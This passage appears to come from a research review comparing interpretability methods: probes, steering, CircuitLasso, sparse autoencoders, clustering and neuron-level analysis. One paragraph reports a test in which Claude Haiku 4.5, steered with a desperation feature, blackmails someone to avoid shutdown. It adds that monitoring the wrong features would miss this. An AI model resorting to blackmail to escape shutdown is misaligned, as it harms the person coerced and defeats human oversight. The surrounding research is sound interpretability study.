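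For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was. Probing worked best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance. For truthfulness, the difference of means was a clearly worse classifier than the best probe, but the probe had only 21% to 64% of its steering effect. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them steered 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used the same kind of text.

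A researcher who cannot test directions by intervening should therefore probably steer with the difference of means rather than the most accurate probe. The difference of means is also more reproducible. When *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) refitted its probes on different subsets of questions in Llama 3.1 8B, the least similar weight vectors typically had a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.99 for the differences of means.

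The theory explains why OLS fails, but Emneby and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee ridge will work. If a model relied on a low-variance direction, a heavy ridge penalty would suppress that direction too. Their evidence on language models comes from one model and one quantity, and their derivation covers continuous targets, while most probes are classifiers. Their loss also covers only the birth decade. When Heinzerling and Inui steered Llama 2 7B along directions for one numeric property, the average rank correlation between steering strength and the model's answer was 0.65 for that property and 0.53 for others. An apparent birth-year direction may therefore work partly by making numbers larger in general.

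In some models, no penalty would help. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that a probe could accurately decode beliefs about a hidden Markov model from OLMo-2-1B, but intervention failed even when it replaced the whole residual stream vector. That vector contains every direction at that site, so the way the probe was fitted cannot explain the failure. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found that in the larger Qwen3.5-9B, replacing only the part of the activations that represented the belief shifted the model's predictions towards the new belief.

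## Recovering a circuit by regression

A probe's direction describes one concept at one point in a network, whereas a circuit links many components across layers. Researchers usually find circuits by testing each link with an intervention, or by estimating the intervention's effect. CircuitLasso, a method by Yin and colleagues, uses only regression. It is the strongest direct case for replacing causal methods with statistics, because they tested it on networks whose circuits are known in advance.

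### How CircuitLasso works

CircuitLasso is the lasso method from the discussion of what observation alone can establish, in which each surviving weight becomes an arrow between two components. Yin and colleagues record the outputs of attention heads and MLPs and average them over the tokens of each prompt, so that each prompt supplies one row of data. For each recorded value xⱼ, they choose weights aᵢⱼ on the earlier values xᵢ to minimise

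Σ (xⱼ − Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢⱼ|,

where the first sum runs over prompts. To see how the penalty removes arrows, take a single predictor with a variance of 1 and minimise the average squared error plus λ|w|. The best weight has the same sign as the covariance between predictor and target, and its size is

|w| = max(|cov| − λ/2, 0).

If λ is 0.2, a covariance of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.4, while a covariance of 0.05 gives a weight of exactly zero. The choice of λ therefore determines how dense the graph is. Ridge regression would shrink both weights but leave both above zero, so nearly every pair of components would stay connected.

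The main alternatives are edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to the connections between components, and EAP-ig, which averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Unlike CircuitLasso, both need backward passes through the model. But CircuitLasso has to consider every pair of locations, so doubling the number of locations roughly quadruples the regression's compute. Yin and colleagues can guarantee that CircuitLasso takes less compute than EAP-ig only when the prompts are long enough relative to the number of locations.

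### Networks with planted circuits

Nobody knows the complete circuit behind an ordinary model's behaviour, so a circuit-finding method's results usually can't be checked against the true circuit. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to follow circuits chosen in advance. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a short program. The other is a six-layer network with four attention heads per layer, trained to follow a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit from GPT-2 Small.

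To plant a circuit, the researchers assigned each step of the program to a particular head or MLP. During training they repeatedly took two inputs, swapped the value of a step between them in the program, and made the same swap in the network. They penalised the network whenever its output differed from the program's. With this penalty alone, components outside the circuit could still affect the output, so the researchers also swapped the values of those components and penalised any change in the output.

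Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out data. Replacing components with their averages also supported the planted circuits. Zero ablation did not, because some components outside the circuits then affected the output. The researchers suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, or that zero ablation is unreliable.

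### The results on 17 tasks

Yin and colleagues used the 16 main networks and the indirect-object network. They scored each graph by its *structural Hamming distance* (SHD), which here is the number of arrows one would have to add or delete to get the true graph. Suppose the true circuit is A→B→C and a method returns A→B and A→C. The returned graph lacks B→C and has an extra arrow, A→C, so its SHD is 2.

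| Method | Mean SHD, 17 tasks | Mean runtime | Mean SHD, 16 main networks | True arrows found, 16 main networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 2.35 | 40% |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 2.19 | 49% |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 3.08 | 30% |
| Returning no arrows | | | 3.31 | 0% |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-ig and three times as fast. The two had identical scores on 11 of the 16 main networks and differed by at most one error on the rest. The nonlinear version had the lowest mean SHD, 2.84, but took 3.7 times as long.

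The last row of the table makes this parity less impressive. Nine of the 16 circuits have only two arrows, so a method that always returned an empty graph would have a mean SHD of 3.31, less than one error worse than CircuitLasso. CircuitLasso did find some true arrows and rarely added spurious ones, and all the spurious arrows in the error breakdown came from two networks. But it missed most of the true arrows and found none of them in four networks, compared with one network for EAP-ig.

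The averages also imply that the indirect-object network was much harder than the others. CircuitLasso and EAP-ig must each have made about 16 errors on it, and EAP about 12. So EAP, the crudest causal approximation, apparently did best on the only task modelled on a circuit from a real language model.

### Which limits matter

Giving the regression the order of the layers is fair, since researchers always know it. Yin and colleagues also describe their data as observational, which is true of the network's internals but less so of the prompts. To match the data that EAP and EAP-ig use, they pooled ordinary prompts with versions deliberately corrupted to change the information the task depends on. This is an experiment on the input, and it gives the regression variation that ordinary text might not contain. Corrupting prompts usually takes little effort, so this does little to weaken the practical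 case for CircuitLasso, but the result does not show that regression on ordinary text would do as well.

The rival methods were also gradient approximations of interventions, so the study did not compare regression with interventions themselves. This is less of a concern because Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, which tests connections by actually intervening, on the same 16 networks and found its accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of EAP-ig. But they found that plain EAP performed poorly, possibly because their training method had made the gradients very small, so CircuitLasso's lead over EAP may not carry over to ordinary models.

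A more serious problem is how the networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues say that penalising the components outside a circuit makes them constant on the task's inputs. These networks would therefore contain few of the unused copies of information that misled probes at the line breaks in Qwen and Llama, and a regression cannot give weight to a component that never varies. The networks are also tiny and perform one task each. Gupta and colleagues think that a method that fails on the benchmark will not be reliable on large models, but that success does not guarantee much.

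There is some evidence that success on a planted circuit may not transfer. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tested a different non-causal method, information flow routes, which connects two components when the output of one is very similar to the input of the other. On a planted indirect-object circuit, the method ranked true connections above false ones 71% of the time, as often as EAP-ig did.

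For ordinary models, where the true circuit is unknown, they measured how closely circuits of many sizes reproduced the full model's preference for the right answer. On the indirect-object task in Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between circuit and full model was 0.83 for information flow routes, 0.74 for random circuits and 0.01 for EAP-ig. Information flow routes, the non-causal method, beat random circuits in 8 of 11 combinations of model and task, but EAP-ig was far ahead in all 11. This scoring favors EAP-ig somewhat, because it replaces activations the same way EAP-ig assumes when choosing a circuit. CircuitLasso is a different method and might do better, but it has not been tested this way.

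Exact patching, which intervenes on every connection, can also produce a poor circuit. On the planted indirect-object circuit, it ranked true connections above false ones only 28% of the time, worse than the random baseline at 44%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

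Ordinary statistics can help recover a circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team resampled the prompts and discarded connections whose estimated effects kept changing sign. On most of the tasks the team entered, its circuits were among those that best matched the full model's behaviour.

### Grammaticality judgements

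CircuitLasso's speed matters most for SAE features because they are so numerous. Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to GPT-2 Small's SAE features on sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or unacceptable. They regressed each layer's features on the previous layer's, then fitted a sparse classifier to predict the linguists' labels from the last layer's features.

To check the circuit, they ablated features in GPT-2 itself and measured how much of the classifier's preference between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" remained. The circuit did about as well as one chosen using estimated causal effects. They also ablated individual arrows, but only by setting weights in their own regression to zero. This shows which arrows the regression depends on but cannot show whether GPT-2 depends on them.

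The classifier that the circuit explains is also weak. It classified 95.7% of the training sentences correctly, but only 72.8% of the test sentences. With a penalty strong enough to reduce the total size of the weights from 9,258 to 0.5, test accuracy was still 69.1%. Most of the accuracy could therefore come from giving nearly every sentence the same answer.

Some of the arrows make sense. For example, a feature for words ending in "-self" persists from layer 8 to layer 12. To check its meaning, the researchers changed "himself" to "him" in "He said that himself was hungry", and the feature's activation fell from 1.35 to zero. But the graph also has an arrow from a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and attribute it to sentences in which the two concepts occur together.

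In the researchers' own example, GPT-2's architecture rules out this link. GPT-2 passes information only forwards through a sentence, and "himself" comes before "hungry", so nothing it computes at "hungry" can affect the "-self" feature at "himself". The researchers could not use this fact in their regression because they had averaged each feature over the whole sentence. Keeping the tokens separate would remove some impossible links, but it would not rule out the link when the hunger word comes first. Testing the link would then require suppressing the hunger feature and checking whether the "-self" feature changed.

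Yin and colleagues use the weights only to rank possible dependencies, not as exact causal effects, but the hunger link shows that even the arrows themselves may be false. This is the method's most serious limit for a researcher who wants to know how a model works. A researcher who only wants a shortlist of connections to test can tolerate some false arrows, but the low share of true arrows found on InterpBench would still be a problem.

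### Removing gender from a profession classifier

CircuitLasso's best practical result comes from a task that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) designed in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the labels perfectly. When they tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession, its accuracy was 61.9% overall and 24.4% for the worst-classified group.

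Their remedy, called SHIFT, uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier. A person inspects the most influential features and ablates those that look irrelevant to the profession. Marks and colleagues inspected 67 features in Pythia-70M and judged 55 irrelevant. Removing these raised accuracy to 88.5%, and retraining the classifier afterwards raised it to 93.1%. The method needed no biographies of female professors or male nurses.

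Yin and colleagues replaced the gradient step with a sparse classifier. They ranked features by the size of their weights, picked the gender-related ones by hand and set them to zero. The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| Linear probing on SAE features | 84.0% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
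| SHIFT | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |

Before retraining, CircuitLasso took 37 seconds on Pythia-70M, while SHIFT took 258. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and SHIFT took 908. These times exclude the manual inspection that both methods need, which may well take longer than the computation.

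Regression did this job as well as the causal estimates, and faster, but without recovering a circuit. Yin and colleagues note that the procedure amounts to training a sparse linear classifier on features from a single layer, which makes it a probe. The linear-probing baseline beat CircuitLasso by about 13 percentage points on both Gemma models until Yin and colleagues retrained the classifier.

SHIFT ablates features inside the language model and then runs the rest of the model, while CircuitLasso edits the inputs to a classifier attached to the model. Editing those inputs is enough to make the classifier fairer, but it would not show whether the language model itself had stopped using gender.

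### A chip whose design is known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a similar test on a much larger system. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and early game consoles, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to its 3,510 transistors as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers understand this chip completely, so they could compare each result with how the chip actually works.

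Granger causality is the analysis most like CircuitLasso. It tests whether adding one signal's past improves a prediction of another signal made from that signal's own past. Applied to average activity in different areas of the chip, it correctly showed that the registers, which store numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

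Other statistical methods picked up real patterns that explained little. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although their function was not directly related to it. A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors as a few underlying signals recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording did not think this revealed much about how the chip processes information.

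Jonas and Kording's causal experiment was no better. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, so a researcher might conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to use while starting up.

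Interventions may still be useful. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors, which is like zero ablation, and checked whether a game still started, which involves a great many operations at once. They think lesions could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Researchers try to isolate an operation when they patch activations between two nearly identical prompts. But the study shows that researchers can get a correct answer to a badly chosen question from an intervention, even with complete recordings.

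### Locating variables in real models

DAS avoids the Donkey Kong problem by starting from a hypothesis about which variables a model computes. Mueller and colleagues compared how well DAS, PCA and SAEs locate such variables. In one task, the variables are a city's continent, country and language. Researchers swap the supposed continent features from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris. If they have found the right features, the model should place Paris in Asia, while its answers about the country and language stay the same.

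The table shows how often such swaps had the predicted effect in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| What the researchers swapped | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 75% | 58% | 63% |
| Selected coordinates of the activation | 68% | 53% | 58% |
| Selected SAE features | 64% | 50% | 55% |
| Selected PCA components | 62% | 48% | 53% |
| The whole activation | 53% | 47% | 47% |

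PCA and SAEs define their units without any causal information, and neither did better than the raw coordinates of the activation. DAS had an advantage, since it optimises the same kind of swap that the test measures. But PCA and SAEs also had help, because the researchers selected the components and features by training on interventions. A purely observational method would have to select them another way.

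PCA came much closer to DAS on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. The researchers looked for the separate position and name signals that Wang and colleagues had found in the S-inhibition heads. For position, the average squared error in predicting the effect of a swap was 2.24 with PCA and 2.20 with DAS. For the name, it was 2.33 with PCA and 2.08 with DAS.

All the methods did poorly at finding a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition. DAS reached only 65% in Llama, even in its best layer, and no method did better than chance in Gemma-2-2B. The models may represent the carry in a form that these methods cannot capture, or they may not compute it at all. The second explanation is plausible because Feucht and colleagues found periodic number signals in Llama, and a model that adds using these signals may not need to carry as people do on paper.

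In the 2025 competition, a team improved on DAS by adding nonlinear functions during training. The simpler version of the team's method raised the averages for Llama's city variables to 84%, 70% and 72%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method of this kind may learn to compute a variable that the model does not contain, so a successful swap would no longer be good evidence that the model contains it.

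## Clustering and other unsupervised summaries of activations

A probe needs labels, and DAS needs a hypothesis about which variables a model computes. Clustering, PCA and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need neither, so they might reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. But they return clusters, components or features for any set of activations, and these may reflect patterns in the text more than anything the model does with it. In Mueller and colleagues' city test, PCA components and SAE features were no better than an activation's raw coordinates for locating a city's continent in the activation, which is some reason to doubt these methods.

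### From one active part to many

All three methods rewrite an activation x as a constant vector b plus a weighted sum of directions from a fixed list:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

They differ mainly in how many of the weights z can be nonzero for any one activation.

| Method | Directions in the list | Active at once | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | One per cluster | 1 | Always 1 |
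| SAE | Usually many more than the activation has dimensions | Often tens or hundreds | Positive |
| PCA | At most one per dimension | All that the researcher keeps | Positive or negative |

An SAE's encoder computes the weights by comparing the activation with one vector per feature and setting most of the results to zero. Its decoder holds the directions.

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because of *superposition*, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. Suppose a network stores two features, both rarely active and never negative, in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h nearly always means that the first feature is active, so replacing negative values of h with zero recovers f₁ almost perfectly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best linear readout captures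 only half the variance of f₁, because f₂ interferes. PCA has the same weakness, since its weights are linear in the activation. K-means could handle this case with a few clusters, but with many features it would need a separate cluster for every common combination.

### Explained variance

The usual score for such a summary is *explained variance*, which compares the summary's error with the error from using the average activation every time:

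explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̂ is the reconstruction and x̄ the average activation. Take four activations, (5, 1), (5, −1), (−5, 1) and (−5, −1). Their average is (0, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 26 from it. K-means with two clusters puts the centres at (5, 0) and (−5, 0), which leaves a squared error of 1 for each activation. The explained variance is 1 − 1/26, or 96%. Yet the network's output might depend only on the second coordinate, which the clusters ignore completely.

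Four clusters, two principal components, and an SAE with features for left, right, up and down (two active at a time) all reconstruct these activations exactly. They describe what the network represents in different units, but since each explains all of the variance, explained variance can't determine which description is correct.

K-means with roughly 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explains a surprisingly high 72% to 87% of the variance in layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Basic SAEs with the same number of features explain about as much, while better SAEs often pass 90%. The first published version of this comparison made clustering look considerably stronger because clusters and SAEs were scored by different definitions of explained variance. The corrected figures use one definition for both. In GPT-2, 3,072 clusters explained about 87%, against about 95% for an SAE with 32 active features.

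An SAE should fit better than k-means when it can combine dozens of directions and k-means can use only one. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for or against SAE features being real. It does show that high explained variance is a poor argument for them, since a method that assumes features don't combine can achieve most of the same explained variance.

### SAEs with random parts

A more direct test is to build artificial activations from known features and check whether an SAE recovers those features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They gave four types of SAE the correct total number of features and the correct number active at once. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity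 with some SAE direction was above 0.8.

When every feature was equally common, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features for each activation, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's result shows that the task was possible, but explained variance gave little indication that the other types had failed.

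In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the activations while missing nearly all the rare features. That would be a serious defect for anyone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

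Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs against a null model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For the null model, they trained versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. If the standard tests detect genuine features, the fully trained SAEs should score much higher than these versions.

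The researchers used three tests besides explained variance:

- For interpretability, a language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most. A second copy then uses the description to guess which of 100 texts activate the feature. Chance is 0.5.
- For sparse probing, researchers pick the single feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as favourable and unfavourable reviews, and classify new texts with it. Chance is again 0.5.
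- For causal editing, they swap selected feature values between prompts, as in Mueller and colleagues' city test. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

The partly random SAEs came close on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but no single version achieved all three scores. The table gives results for one common type of SAE.

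| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5 on causal editing, because it leaves every other attribute intact, so the 0.55 for random directions is close to failure. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so near-ties in those two cases mean very little.

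The version that did match on causal editing was also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction starting at r could still move to 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any perpendicular direction of length one, and so reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity with a real feature to about 0.31. The scores then fell only to 0.68 for causal editing and 0.64 for sparse probing, which is better evidence for the researchers' point.

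"Match" is still too strong a word for the results as a whole, since the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, across three layers in two models. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs. That seems right, because with tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will probably track any given topic fairly well by chance.

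The causal editing result is also a problem for defenders of intervention, because it shows that an intervention can be almost as weak a test as a correlation. The researchers train a selector to choose which feature values to copy, and when the set of directions is large enough, the selector has many ways to make the edit work. Arad and colleagues' warning about flexible versions of DAS also applies here.

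### Looking past the score

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn warn that interpretability researchers often define a metric and measure it carefully without ever establishing that it tracks the property they care about. They illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that share the same means, standard deviations and correlation but look very different when plotted. They also describe how their own group tried a new penalty for training SAEs. The summary statistics looked promising, and the researchers realised they were misleading only after reading through individual features.

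Olah and Jermyn's remedy is to look at the data for patterns too intricate to be noise or an artefact of the measurement. But reading through features would not have caught the problem in Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues found perfectly readable features in their partly random SAEs, including one for "terms related to measurements and quantities". Readable features are weak evidence by Olah and Jermyn's own condition, because a pattern reveals something about a network only if it could not have come from anywhere else, and text already contains plenty of patterns. They make the same complaint about saliency maps, which can look highly structured because the original image is.

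### Two features for green

A readable feature may play no part in the computation that a researcher wants to explain. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, an informal series from Anthropic, asked a model "What is the color of grass?" and found two features that both seemed to represent green. The features were active at the same token in similar middle layers, and similar texts activated them most. Both features directly raised the scores of words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other left it unchanged.

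The two features differed in what they connected to. The researchers ranked each feature's connections to later features by the weight between the two, adjusted for how they are active together on ordinary text. The feature with no effect mainly fed features concerned with hexadecimal colour codes, such as #6dbe5b, while the other fed features for naming colours, including one that makes the model output the word "green". This suggested that the apparently useless feature should matter when the model is asked for the hex value of green. Suppressing the feature on that prompt changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

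They then collected ten groups of three to five features. Within each group the features looked alike, but suppressing only one of them changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, varying what it knew about each feature. If the right feature comes in place r among n candidates, the score is

(r − 1) / (n − 1),

so 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5.

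| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Guessing would rank the right feature third on average in a group of five. The activating texts alone improve that to about 2.8, and all three kinds of information together improve it to about 2.4. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers chose groups whose features were hard to tell apart, so the scores don't measure how often activating texts mislead people in general. But they show that when several features respond to the same topic, reading the activating texts is barely better than guessing which feature affects the answer.

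The downstream connections are also observational evidence. They come from the weights and from records of which features are active together, so computing them doesn't require changing anything in a run. A better observational summary, which described where a feature's output goes, recovered part of what the usual descriptions had missed, but interventions were still necessary to establish the right answers.

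Goel and colleagues also tried this on several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. The test scenario lets the model avoid shutdown by blackmailing someone, which it normally declines to do. One feature connected to features about acting on desperation. The rest connected to features about discussing it, so someone monitoring the model with one of those would have been watching for talk about desperation. Steering with the first feature made the model blackmail, and steering with the others had no effect.

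### Clustering to improve a gradient

Clusters can also be useful when nobody thinks the network computes with them. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a method from Anthropic for reading out the concepts at a model's intermediate layers. A *Jacobian* is a table of gradients that records how fast each number in a later activation changes with each number in an earlier one. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions and uses the result to translate an intermediate activation into words. Some positions have very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average.

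In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described an improved version called the J++ lens. They cluster the activations at each layer, fit a separate Jacobian Jₖ to each cluster k, and combine them with learned weights:

J = Σₖ αₖJₖ.

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The final J is still a single linear map for each layer, so using the lens doesn't involve the clusters. The J++ lens was more reliable than the J-lens at revealing the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning. Clustering may not account for all of the improvement, because the J++ lens also filters out spurious words and adopts a change to the gradient calculation from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*.

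K-means suits this kind of job because the clusters only have to separate positions with informative gradients from positions with noisy ones, and the quality of the readout shows whether they do. The information about how one layer affects another comes from the gradients, which estimate the effects of small interventions.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers train SAEs because individual neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression was mostly wrong. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the idea. The best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shaped contours, which both have. On this view, neurons group related things, sometimes through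 a chain of associations. One neuron in a language model responded to "iy", then to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself".

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. For GPT-2 XL, the Hindustan Times reported in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that the figure was about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, compared with the 1.7% Cammarata had interpreted in 2023. These estimates depend heavily on what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, the lead researcher on the modular addition study, considers the essay's definition too loose and thinks several of its examples still mix meanings, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

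Later work has tested the idea with interventions. A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), argues that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. As testingthewaters (2026) recounts in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised loss by just 2.9% in a model that uses only some of its MLPs for each token. Most weak activations therefore seem to matter little, which would make it easier to describe what a neuron does.

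In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output, and tested their hypotheses partly by switching neurons off. In at most about 1% of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. As with the two green features, what activates this neuron is a poor guide to what it does. The prompts have little in common, and an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

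If the claim holds, it removes one of the main weaknesses of unsupervised summaries. The architecture determines what the neurons are, so researchers would not have to choose between clusters, components and rival SAEs that fit equally well. They could run regressions directly on the neurons, and an ablation would remove part of the actual network without introducing reconstruction error.

A list of what each neuron does separately would not show which neurons a particular answer depends on, or how they work together. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when it is active alongside another neuron, and the list would not show that.

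## False discoveries and unstable results in both kinds of method

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the fish's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested a very large number of spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

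*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes the same check for neural networks. Researchers run their whole analysis on a null model, such as a network with random weights, and see whether they still get an explanation.

The paper's example uses BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence, took the principal components of each layer, and correlated each component with whether the review was favourable. Some correlations were significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A linear probe on the same activations also did better than chance.

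The correlations could be due to chance. If researchers test 600 components at a threshold of 0.05, about 30 will pass even if none is related to the label. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.00008. The researchers do not expect their correlations to survive such a correction.

The probe probably succeeds because even a BERT with random weights gives each word its own fixed starting vector, so the average over a sentence depends on which words it contains. A probe can learn from these averages that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. Its success therefore doesn't show that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

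The paper separates four kinds of failure:

- *Estimation error*: the result changes with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researchers forget to correct for multiple tests.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch between estimand and claim*: the researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another.

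The BERT example combines estimation error with a mismatch. Standard statistical practice deals with the estimation error, and null models deal with much of the mismatch. Neither removes non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems.

### Too many fits and too many causes

In probes and other predictive methods, non-identifiability mostly takes the form of *underspecification*, where the data do not determine which of several models is right. For example, in the network whose two units always agreed, a regression could divide the weight between them in any way.

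*Overdetermination*, where a network has several pathways and each is sufficient, is more of a problem for causal methods. Suppose the input X is 0 or 1, units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting only A to 0 doesn't change the output, because B still carries the signal, and the same is true of setting only B to 0. A circuit containing A, B, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between A and B, because the two single-unit circuits are the same size.

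Researchers can distinguish these circuits with a different intervention. If they set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0, which rules it out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, so the circuit containing both remains.

Researchers can therefore reduce underspecification by restricting which explanations they allow, for example by penalizing large weights, and reduce overdetermination by making more varied interventions. The example was easy because we knew where the two pathways were. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined toy networks exhaustively, and according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remained even after the researchers kept only circuits that were both faithful and minimal.

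### Probes and SAEs on networks that learned nothing

Researchers who use probes have worried about false discoveries for years. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a control task in which each word gets a random label and a probe is trained to predict it. The probe can do this only by memorising which label goes with which word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, and a simpler probe scores 95% and 70%. The simpler probe is less accurate but more selective, and it gives better evidence about the network because memorising explains less of its success.

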